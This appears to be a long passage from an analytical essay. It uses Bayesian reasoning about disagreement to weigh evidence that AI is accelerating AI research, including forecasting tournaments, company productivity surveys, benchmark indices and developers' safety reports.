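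Bamber, Barron and Stober came to a similar conclusion in *Differential interpretations and trading volume*. They measured differing interpretations by how analysts changed their annual earnings forecasts after hearing one quarter's results, and confirmed that trading without much price movement reflects such differences.

The market data are good evidence that professionals who receive the same public number often disagree about what it means, which is the starting point of the theory in the 2016 article. They don't show that the disagreement would survive unlimited announcements. A company's earnings for the year become known within months, so analysts can find out whose reading was right, but the questions in the AI dispute may never get such a clear answer. Trading volume also doesn't show why investors read a number differently. They could have private information, or they could tend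 to dismiss news that conflicts with their earlier opinions.

### Is it bias?

The main rival explanation for all of this evidence is that people accept what suits them and find fault with what doesn't, as psychologists have long argued. In the classic experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave 48 undergraduates with strong views on the death penalty the same two studies, one supporting each side. The students found the study that supported their own view more convincing, and both sides became more confident. Many later researchers have treated such divergence as a sign of biased reading.

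Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, questioned this by putting Bayesian and biased learning into a single formal model to find out when each produces these patterns. Bullock (2009), in *Partisan Bias and the Bayesian Ideal in the Study of Public Opinion*, went further. He examined the models and showed that learning need not create agreement among Bayesians. Disagreement among partisans is therefore never clear evidence of bias, contrary to the common argument that Bayesians must agree more as they learn and that partisans who don't must be biased. Bullock still thinks most partisans are not Bayesians, although their reactions to new information come surprisingly close to the ideal.

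Scrutinising only unwelcome evidence can be rational. *Belief patterns with information processing* (Vaccari, 2024) gives an example in which two people must bet on A or B, and a correct bet pays 1. One starts with a probability of 0.7 for A and the other with 0.3. A report has a summary, which is right three times in five, and a detailed part, which is right four times in five but takes time and effort worth 0.1 to read. The summary favours A, so their probabilities for A rise to 0.78 and 0.39. The details are worth only about 0.02 to the first person, because even if they favoured B, the two answers would then be almost equally probable and switching the bet would gain little. The first person therefore stops reading. The details are worth 0.19 to the second person, who reads on, finds that they favour B, and drops to 0.14. The report as a whole favours B, yet the first person has become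 surer of A, which would look like confirmation bias to an onlooker who ignored the effort of reading.

Fryer and colleagues concede that no experiment like theirs can reject Bayesian updating outright, because a sufficiently elaborate set of prior beliefs could account for any answers the participants gave. This weakens the defence, since a theory that can accommodate every result gains little support from any one of them. The dispute continues in psychology. *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019) defends a meta-analysis that found similar levels of partisan bias in liberals and conservatives, against critics who objected that the underlying studies had measured rational updating.

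Better measurement can narrow the question. A researcher who knows a person's prior and what that person thinks each signal means can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far the person's belief should move. *Learning Together Slowly* (Hill, 2017) criticised earlier studies of political learning for not measuring all of these inputs, and reported an experiment that did. The subjects were "cautious Bayesians". Another check uses the fact that a Bayesian expects her belief to stay the same on average. Evidence on one question may happen to favour her side, but if her beliefs shift towards her side on question after question, she is misreading the evidence by her own standards.

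We shouldn't expect one explanation to cover every disagreement. In the model by Gentzkow and colleagues, a small bias causes large disagreements only because the reader then uses Bayes' rule to judge her sources. Removing the bias would fix the problem in that model but wouldn't help Nadia and Tom, who are unbiased.

### Forecasters who disagree about AI

In 2022, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts on AI and other dangers were far more worried about catastrophe than superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. In April and May 2023, they brought together 22 people from the two camps to test whether discussion and evidence could reduce their disagreement about AI. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in March 2024, describes the project. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents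 work together to find out why they disagree.

The concerned group, all of them experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. After many hours of reading and discussion, neither group had moved substantially towards the other. Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was expected to close about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty. The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would do severe harm to humanity at some time in the next thousand years, with median forecasts of 40% and 30%.

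The 5% figure may reflect weak near-term evidence rather than lasting disagreement. To go from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic's odds would have to rise about two hundredfold. Hardly any event before 2030 is two hundred times as probable if a catastrophe is coming by 2100 as it is otherwise. The two groups could therefore agree on what the near-term evidence means and still expect it to change their forecasts little. Agreement would then come late, as in the standard model with weak signals, whereas doubt about the likelihoods might prevent it altogether. The size of the expected change can't distinguish between these cases. To tell them apart, we would need to compare the forecasters' likelihood ratios, so each forecaster would have to state how probable the evidence was with and without a coming catastrophe. The study appeared in a journal the following year as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*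 (Rosenberg 2025).

Opponents can also look at track records, which Clara and Omar could not do in the earlier example. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions from the 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants, that had resolved by mid-2025. Overall, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, which gives neither side a reason to defer to the other. We would also expect this result if the two groups can agree about the next few years of signals but disagree about what those signals imply for the end of the century.

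The institute now tracks such beliefs through a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which introduced the survey, reported few differences between experts and superforecasters, though experts tended to expect faster progress where they differed. The panel's fourth round dealt with the subject of the AI dispute itself. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the researchers designed its questions around the idea that AI could set off an explosion of capabilities by helping to build better AI.

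In June 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presented the eighth round of its panel, the first to repeat a question from the opening round in summer 2025. The repeated question measures how far each group's forecasts moved over about a year of the same public news. It can't explain why they moved, or didn't, unless the panel also asks what each forecaster took that news to mean.

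## Company reports of staff productivity

Much of the public evidence that AI speeds up AI development comes from the companies that build it. The best-known figures appear in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged (added to its shared codebase), compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, a model then in internal use, as they would have without AI.

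The dispute is mainly about what Anthropic's staff would produce and report if AI helped them only a little, and less about the figures themselves. Let A be a labour speedup of about 4, which takes the poll at face value, and B a speedup of about 1.5, close to Redwood Research's best guess. An optimist thinks the reports closely track how much AI helps, while a sceptic thinks they would look much the same whether A or B is true. Neither side has published its likelihoods, so the numbers in this table are illustrative.

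| Report | Optimist's likelihoods (A, B) | Ratio | Sceptic's likelihoods (A, B) | Ratio | What more data of the same kind would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude writes over 80% of merged code | 0.9, 0.3 | 3 | 0.9, 0.75 | 1.2 | How much time staff save when Claude writes the code |
| Engineers merge eight times as much code | 0.6, 0.1 | 6 | 0.6, 0.3 | 2 | How much research the extra code is worth |
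| Staff estimate a fourfold gain | 0.6, 0.1 | 6 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1.5 | How far staff overestimate their gains |

The optimist and the sceptic agree about what they would see under A and disagree only about what they would see under B. If both start at even odds and multiply the three likelihood ratios, the optimist reaches a probability of 0.99 for A and the sceptic reaches 0.78.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the reports are independent once the state is known, and this assumption favours the optimist. Anthropic points out that the growth in code fits its employees' impression of large gains. But the two would also agree if employees felt faster because they saw much more code appearing, whether or not that code advanced their research.

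### What the code figures measure

Anthropic's logs cover every merged line, so there is no sampling error to reduce. If anything, the 80% figure for Claude's share of the code is too low, because the company's tracking misses some of Claude's code and counts automatically generated lines as not Claude's. But a share of code is hard to convert into a speedup, as Redwood Research points out. If engineers hand all their coding to Claude and spend the time saved writing instructions and checking results, Claude's share is 100% but the labour speedup is close to 1. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck.

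The eightfold figure says more, since it measures output. Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Kwa tried to work out what it implies using a standard economic model. Research output depends on the amount of code and on everything else that researchers do, such as thinking and planning experiments, and each is weighted by its share of their time before AI. Suppose that coding took half of their time, code output rose eightfold and AI helped with nothing else. Then

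labour speedup = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 ≈ 2.83

The estimated labour speedup hardly depends on whether extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If code is a poor substitute for other work, staff will have moved most of their time away from coding. They must then be coding about 23 times faster to produce eight times as much code, which gives a speedup of 2.75. If code is a very good substitute, they now spend 95% of their time on it and work at about four times the old speed, which gives a speedup of 3.07. The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 after allowing for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code. Kwa settled on about 2.5, though some METR colleagues disagreed.

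The sceptic replies that each line of code now represents less useful work. AI tends to use more lines for the same job. In an early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a plausible range of 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives 4.4, which lowers Kwa's estimate to roughly 2. Staff also write code they would not have bothered with before, such as a tool for drawing a diagram of a project's tasks. If half of the remaining code adds nothing to research, the real increase in code is about 2.2 times. The square root of 2.2 is 1.48, which almost exactly matches state B.

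Kwa doubts that the discount is so large. Code per person rose from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the following quarter and then to 8 times. AI was already writing most of the code when the rise began, so the wordiness of AI code explains little of it. Researchers who use their time sensibly would also spend little of it on worthless code. Kwa concedes that they may not be so sensible, since writing code with AI is often fun.

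Counting more lines would not help determine whether the real increase is 2.2 or 8. Other data might help, for example if Anthropic measured how its staff now divide their time and how much of the new code anyone uses.

### The fourfold survey

The fourfold figure first appeared in April 2026 in the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks. Technical staff had estimated their productivity gain over working without AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about fourfold. Anthropic said it took the result seriously but judged that overall progress had sped up less than twofold.

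Redwood Research objected that Anthropic had published neither the question nor the method. A fourfold gain might mean a labour speedup of 4, that AI was worth as much as hiring three more people like each member of staff, or that last week's work would have taken four weeks without AI. Doubling everyone's speed is worth considerably more than doubling the headcount, so the same answer could describe different situations.

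Anthropic's June essay partly clarified this by explaining that the poll asked about the kinds of projects staff would have worked on anyway, which should exclude jobs they took on only because AI made them easy. Anthropic also said the true gain was probably somewhat lower than fourfold, since many respondents might not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases.

Reported gains depend heavily on how the question is worded. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent said that AI had made their work three times faster. When METR asked in three different ways how much more *valuable* their work had become, the medians were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR attributes the gap to people spending some of the time they save on things like an interactive dashboard, which would have taken far longer by hand but doesn't matter much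 to the project.

METR also reviewed seven respondents who had reported gains of tenfold or more in at least two answers. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value. They may be better calibrated because they know that people overestimate such gains, they may be overcorrecting for that tendency, or they may do different work. METR weakly favoured the first explanation, but the survey data can't show which is correct.

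A larger survey would not settle the main dispute either. Suppose answers in Anthropic's poll typically differ from the centre by a factor of two. With 130 respondents, the 95% range for the centre is about 3.5 to 4.5. With 13,000, it would be 3.95 to 4.05. Everyone would then know very precisely what staff say, but a reported 4 could still be a true 4 with no exaggeration or a true 1.5 exaggerated by a factor of 2.7. As with Anna and Ben, the data determine the reported figure, and each observer's prior determines how much of it they attribute to exaggeration.

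Redwood Research tried to get around this by comparing the figure with the pace of AI progress. By its conversion, a true labour speedup of 4 would mean a progress speedup of about 1.75, which would be a dramatic change. If Redwood's author had believed it, their median forecast for the automation of coding would have moved from four years away to about 1.3 years. But Anthropic attributed the recent gains it could identify to human research, not to help from AI. Redwood thought a true fourfold labour speedup was very unlikely, guessed 1.55, and suspected that Anthropic employees who had considered the matter in detail were closer to 1.5 than to 4.

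The optimist can reply that a progress speedup of 1.75 is still less than twofold, as Anthropic said. Anthropic and Redwood disagree more sharply about how large the productivity uplift would have to be to double the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that it would take about ten times the uplift it had observed, or roughly fortyfold, while Redwood estimated about fivefold. The two estimates could be reconciled if the survey answers don't measure a labour speedup at all, and a reported 40 corresponds to a true 5. Redwood said that this would be reasonable if it was what Anthropic meant, but that the company should say so.

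### Felt speed and measured speed

Researchers can measure the exaggeration by comparing what people say with how long their work takes. METR did this in a 2025 trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly assigning each task to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had sped them up by about 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it and felt like about 80, so the developers overestimated their speed by a factor of roughly 1.5.

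If the same factor applied to the fourfold figure, the true speedup would be about 2.7, roughly halfway between the two states. A sceptic could also apply the gap between speed and value in METR's survey, which would lower the estimate to between 1.3 and 1.8. An optimist would reply that Anthropic's question already excluded the extra jobs that cause much of that gap. Kwa adds that the developers in the trial overestimated partly because they had little experience with AI tools, unlike Anthropic's staff.

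The measured slowdown applies to tools available between February and June 2025. METR began a second trial with newer tools that August, and METR (2026) reported the results in February. For ten developers from the original trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks with the largest expected gains. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off some developers. In addition, people who run several AI agents at once find it hard to say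 how long any one task took. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models do materially speed up developers but that the trial's method no longer works.

The failure of the trial is itself a signal that the two sides would read differently. An optimist would say that developers refuse to give up AI because it helps them enormously. A sceptic would say that they refuse because they expect it to help, and that developers in the first trial expected gains too. So this evidence also depends on how much people overestimate their gains, which is what METR ran the trial to measure.

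Comparing surveys over time avoids part of the problem. If staff always exaggerate by the same factor, a reported rise from 2 to 4 is still a true doubling. But the gains that Anthropic's staff reported did not rise steadily. For Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, heavy users reported a median gain of twofold and a mean of over threefold. For Opus 4.6, the median was again twofold and the mean was lower, at about 2.5. The median then reached about fourfold with Mythos Preview. Hjalmar Wijk, whose comments wunan reposted on LessWrong, suspected that the figures for Opus 4.5 were inflated as well. The two earlier surveys each had fewer than 20 respondents, and the exaggeration factor may have changed between surveys. Kwa expects people to waste more time on enjoyable but unimportant code as AI speeds them up.

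Epoch AI, a research organisation, has tried to measure productivity without relying on people's own estimates. It took the changes that contributors merged into the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to make each change without AI. By their estimates, on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor merged work that would have taken more than 24 hours. This method doesn't measure whether the work was worth doing. The models' estimates may also be wrong, but researchers can check them by having engineers do some of the tasks by hand.

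### A survey intended to rule something out

The sceptic suspects that staff in the surveys described so far overstate what AI does. In Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the worry is that staff might understate it. The company wanted to show that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate research. Because the model had passed most of the automated tests, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought it could.

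In its May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so staff who put the chance at 40% and staff who put it at 0.1% had to tick the same box. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that the company would use it to decide whether to rule out a higher danger level, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

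Five of the 16 had originally chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never answered the question directly, yet Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR had no reason to think the company put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Rechecking only the answers that point to danger can turn a mixed result into a unanimous one, much as the insider who always says yes makes the same statement in either state.

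Suppose the two possible states are that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher or that it could not. Someone who trusts the survey might give a unanimous no a probability of 0.05 in the first state and 0.9 in the second, which divides the odds of the first by 18. A sceptic might accept the 0.9 but replace the 0.05 with 0.5, which divides the odds by only 1.8. If both start with a probability of 0.2 for the first state, the one who trusts the survey ends at about 0.01 and the sceptic at 0.12. They disagree about what staff would say if the model were more capable. If 1,600 employees had answered instead of 16, each no could still have meant anything from 0% to just under 50%, and the framing and the follow-up would have been the same.

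METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of research. It advised Anthropic to survey more people, use neutral wording and offer an answer such as "less than 1%". It also criticised the company for treating full automation as the only route to danger, since AI that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction could still speed up progress enormously.

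Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about Mythos Preview. One thought that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months of work on the surrounding software. The company expected that discussing the question with the respondents would lower those numbers, as it had before, but this time it published the answers without doing so.

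A company can have reasons to report either large or small productivity gains. Large gains help sell its products, but a twofold speedup is also a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In August 2026, the company's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible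 that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR could compare the two versions because it had unusual access. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the wider assessment, reading employee surveys and interviewing about 15 people. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Readers outside the company therefore have to judge, for each state, both what Anthropic's staff would have said and what METR would have concluded from the redacted evidence.

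## Jumps in benchmark scores

Benchmark scores avoid one weakness of staff surveys, because outsiders can run many of the tests themselves. But the scores don't show why a model improved. When a new model scores far above the trend, AI may have helped its developers do better research, which would mean that AI is speeding up its own development. The jump could also come from the developers' own good idea, more computing power for training, or tuning the model to the tests, none of which would mean that.

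### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark is useful only for a short time, because at first every model scores close to zero, and a year or two later the best models all score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by combining 41 tests, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different exams.

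As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. Together they determine the score to expect:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. If a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same progress raises the score more than twice as much on ARC-AGI, so a large jump on one benchmark is poor evidence that progress has sped up.

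Epoch estimates every capability, difficulty and slope jointly, from the scores alone. Models that took several tests link those tests together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Google DeepMind funded the paper, but Epoch owns the index. A single number summarizes capability fairly well because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks.

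The scores don't determine the scale. Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged, and so would doubling both and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore chooses the scale by convention, putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This choice doesn't affect comparisons between rates of progress, since the ratio of two rates is the same in any units. But Epoch could also rewrite the formula in terms of the exponential of capability without changing the predicted scores, and progress that is steady on the present index would then accelerate on the new one.

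### What a steeper line can show

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the method could detect an acceleration. They generated artificial scores for models whose capabilities suddenly began to rise twice as fast, and fitted a line with one bend. With moderate noise, they found the bend within two or three months if every model had sped up. But when they generated scores with no acceleration, they still detected one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

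If the method never missed a real doubling, a reported doubling would be 1/0.38, or about 2.6, times as probable if the doubling was real as if it wasn't. That would raise a prior of 0.1 to only 0.23, so Ho and colleagues recommend treating such a detection as a reason to investigate further. An optimist and a sceptic could both accept the likelihood ratio of 2.6, because it comes from a simulation. But it only concerns whether the line has become steeper. They would still have to decide how probable a steeper line is when AI contributes little to research, which the simulation doesn't address.

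The real scores contain one precedent for such a jump. The method placed a bend in April 2024, when the yearly rise went from 0.352 to 0.689 on the paper's own scale, a 1.95-fold acceleration, just below the twofold threshold that Ho and colleagues had set. Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code until the following year, so AI assistance is an unlikely cause. Ho and colleagues associate the faster progress with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, although the bend came several months before those models. A sceptic can fairly say that the pace nearly doubled once without much help from AI and could do so again.

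Ho and colleagues went on to separate computing power from everything else, for which they needed data other than scores. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three families, each of which Meta had trained with a single recipe. By their central estimate, better algorithms alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, out of a total of 0.55. The plausible range was 0.1 to 0.5, or anything from a fifth of the progress to nine tenths. And b includes improvements that people thought of as well as any that AI helped to find, so even a precise estimate would not isolate AI's contribution.

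### Causes that leave the same scores

Epoch makes no assumptions about a model's computing power, release date or developer when it calculates the index. Two models with identical scores get the same index value, regardless of how their developers achieved those scores. The table compares the four causes on this basis.

| Cause | Scores if it happens once | Scores if it continues | Other evidence that could identify it |
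|---|---|---|---|
| AI assists the research | A jump, then the old slope | A steeper slope | Similar projects with and without AI |
| People have better ideas | A jump, then the old slope | A steeper slope | Records of who thought of each improvement |
| Training uses more computing power | A jump, then the old slope | A steeper slope | The computation used for each model |
| Developers tune models to the tests | A jump, then the old slope | A steeper slope | New tests that developers have not seen |

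More releases would show whether a jump was a single event or the start of a faster trend, but not what caused it, because the causes in the rows predict the same scores. Tuning is the only cause that scores could reveal, and only if the scores came from different tests.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data, mainly capability benchmarks, may not reflect how much research AI automates. They propose tracking other quantities, including capital's share of spending on AI research. That share should rise if AI is replacing researchers' work, because companies would spend relatively more on computing and less on staff. It could also rise because chips became scarce, but that is easier to check than anything in the record of benchmark scores.

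### The Mythos Preview jump

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. It placed both on its own version of the index, which adds internal benchmarks to public ones. Earlier Claude models had followed a nearly straight line, and Mythos Preview was well above it. The newsletter article *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Anthropic's estimates of the change, which depend heavily on where the line is allowed to bend:

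| Model at which the line bends | Points per year before | Points per year after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

The title comes from the larger figure, since two months at 4.28 times the old pace is about 8.6 months of progress. But on Anthropic's chart the score appears to rise from about 153 to 161, and eight points at the old rate is about six months of progress. Todd also arrived at six months in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, and added that this progress took three months, counting the time until a full release. A single model can't determine a new slope, so estimates of the acceleration range from about twofold to more than fourfold.

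Anthropic attributed the advances to human research. It said it had interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that they made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. It acknowledged that this was its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details were "research-sensitive". External reviewers received more information than the public did.

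Interviews are the right kind of evidence because they can help show whether AI caused the jump, which cannot be determined from scores. But outsiders have to judge the speaker as well as the claim, as Nadia and Tom did. Only a doubling caused by AI counts under Anthropic's safety policy, so the company had a reason to attribute the jump to something else. Outside estimates nevertheless support its explanation. Todd, who doubted the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff survey, used a labour speedup of 1.6 and calculated that it would multiply the pace of progress by only about 1.2, which is too little to explain even the smaller estimate of the jump.

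Todd thought a fluke or an unusually large increase in training computation more plausible. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. The estimates of k by Ho and colleagues give a rough idea of what this could be worth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on their scale and 20 points apart on Epoch's, so one unit is about 24 points. If training computation also rose fivefold, capability would rise by

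0.168 × ln(5) × 24 ≈ 6.5 points

The values of k for the three separate families, 0.12 to 0.20, give between about 4.6 and 7.7 points. Extra computing power could therefore account for most of an eight-point jump without any unusual ideas from people or AI, but nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that it did. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found no reliable figures for the computing power used to train recent models. It cites a speculative estimate of 10^27 operations for Mythos Preview, which would be close to the industry's long-run trend. A model on the industry's trend could still be above Anthropic's own trend.

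The jump may also be smaller than it looks. Anthropic may optimise its models more for its internal benchmarks than for the public ones. Ramez Naam, a futurist and writer, converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's public scale and found that Mythos Preview was roughly on trend. As Todd points out in a note, the converted score comes from Anthropic's own data, so it is not a second measurement. The comparison is different because Epoch's trend line includes models from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic had been behind on that scale, so it could jump above its own trend line by catching up with competitors.

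Naam reportedly had Claude do the conversion, and the result for one older model doesn't match the public score. Anthropic had also apparently set the scale using the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made its numbers too high. That error would not affect the ratio between the old and new slopes, but the choice of benchmarks would. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and more tasks that a model carries out independently, while mathematics has more influence on the top end of Epoch's index. Claude models are known for doing better at coding, and worse at tasks involving images, than their overall capability would predict. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight.

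Other tests didn't settle how large the jump was. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Todd inferred a time horizon of around 40 hours for Mythos Preview from its index score, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* inferred 87 hours. Both estimates exceeded the longest task in METR's set, which took 30 hours. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

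Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement, and its scores were back on the earlier trend line. We would expect this if the jump came from Mythos Preview's larger size, since Opus belongs to a smaller tier. It is little evidence about whether AI assistance contributed to the jump, because Anthropic must have developed most of Opus 4.7 before Mythos Preview was available. Anthropic said it did not know whether the faster trend would continue.

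Suppose the index keeps rising by 28.8 points a year. One analyst might attribute 10 of those points to human ideas, 8 to computing power and 10.8 to AI. Another might attribute 12 to human ideas, 16 to computing power and 0.8 to AI. Both breakdowns add up to 28.8, so the analysts would predict the same scores for as long as the pace lasted. METR's later estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic raises the same question of how much of the increase to credit to AI.

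### Naam's case against a runaway loop

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself. But Naam argues that, on the best current data, the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

In a simple version of the loop, each gain in capability produces a further gain r times as large, which produces another r times as large as that, and so on. If r is less than 1, the total is 1/(1 − r) times the original gain. If r is 1 or more, the gains never die out. A loop that needs to be five to ten times stronger to reach r = 1 has an r of 0.1 to 0.2, so feedback adds between 11% and 25% to the original gain. The essay's own model is more elaborate, but it has the same distinction between feedback that fades and feedback that sustains itself.

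Naam also argues that progress requires exponentially more resources, that ideas get harder to find, and that there were no signs of acceleration as of September 2026. But if ideas get harder to find, the lack of acceleration is weaker evidence that AI contributes little, because better AI may be needed just to keep up the pace, as Naam acknowledges. Suppose that without AI the index would have slowed from 15 points a year to 10, and AI assistance kept it at 15. The index would still rise in a straight line, even though AI had made progress 1.5 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

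A straight line is therefore strong evidence against a runaway loop but weaker evidence that AI contributes little. An optimist who thinks AI has greatly increased researchers' output can accept everything Naam says about the loop but would still disagree with him about how fast progress would be without AI, which the index doesn't measure. Naam adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, that this forecast could be wrong too, and that better data are needed.

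### Google's steady line and its chief's remark

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI is automating some components of the work with humans still involved. Decrypt (2026), in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

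Google's explanation of Argon's jump is similar to the ones outsiders gave for Mythos Preview, except that it came from the developer. Scores from other companies' models can't confirm it, but they put the jump in context. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, reports that Argon entered the independent Artificial Analysis index in ninth place. A model can score well above its developer's trend and still trail its competitors, and a developer that is behind has more room for sudden gains.

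On 16 October FutureSearch predicted that a Gemini model would first top that index around November 2027. Gemini 4 Carbon did so on 28 October, nine points ahead of Argon (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*). Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

In an interview the *Financial Times* published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, credited recursive self-improvement for both the quality of the new models and the faster release schedule (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). AI now helps researchers design architectures, adjust settings, generate training data and find faults in the next models. Kavukcuoglu did not say that the loop ran on its own, and he said that people would continue to oversee it.

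The company's two statements may describe different things, so it need not have changed its mind within two months, and neither statement need be false. The October report concerned the speed of the whole research process up to Argon, and three of the four models came later. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster, by dividing the same progress among more releases. And AI can be a major factor in progress that is no faster than before, as in the example of a line that would otherwise have slowed.

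The two statements were also made in different circumstances. A safety report that found a significant acceleration might have obliged Google to take further precautions, while someone giving an interview about successful products has reason to tell a more exciting story. A reader who trusts the report will take the remark as loose wording, and one who trusts Kavukcuoglu will think the report missed something or is already out of date. They could both follow new Gemini models for years without settling their disagreement. An estimate of how fast the models would have improved without AI assistance would help much more.

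### Perplexity as a yardstick

Companies also disagree about which measure to track. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

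Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each possible next word (strictly, to each fragment of a word), and the measure depends on the probabilities, p, that it gave to the words that actually came next:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

If those probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as though the model were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity doesn't reach a ceiling of 100%, unlike the score on a test that models can pass, and developers already calculate it routinely.

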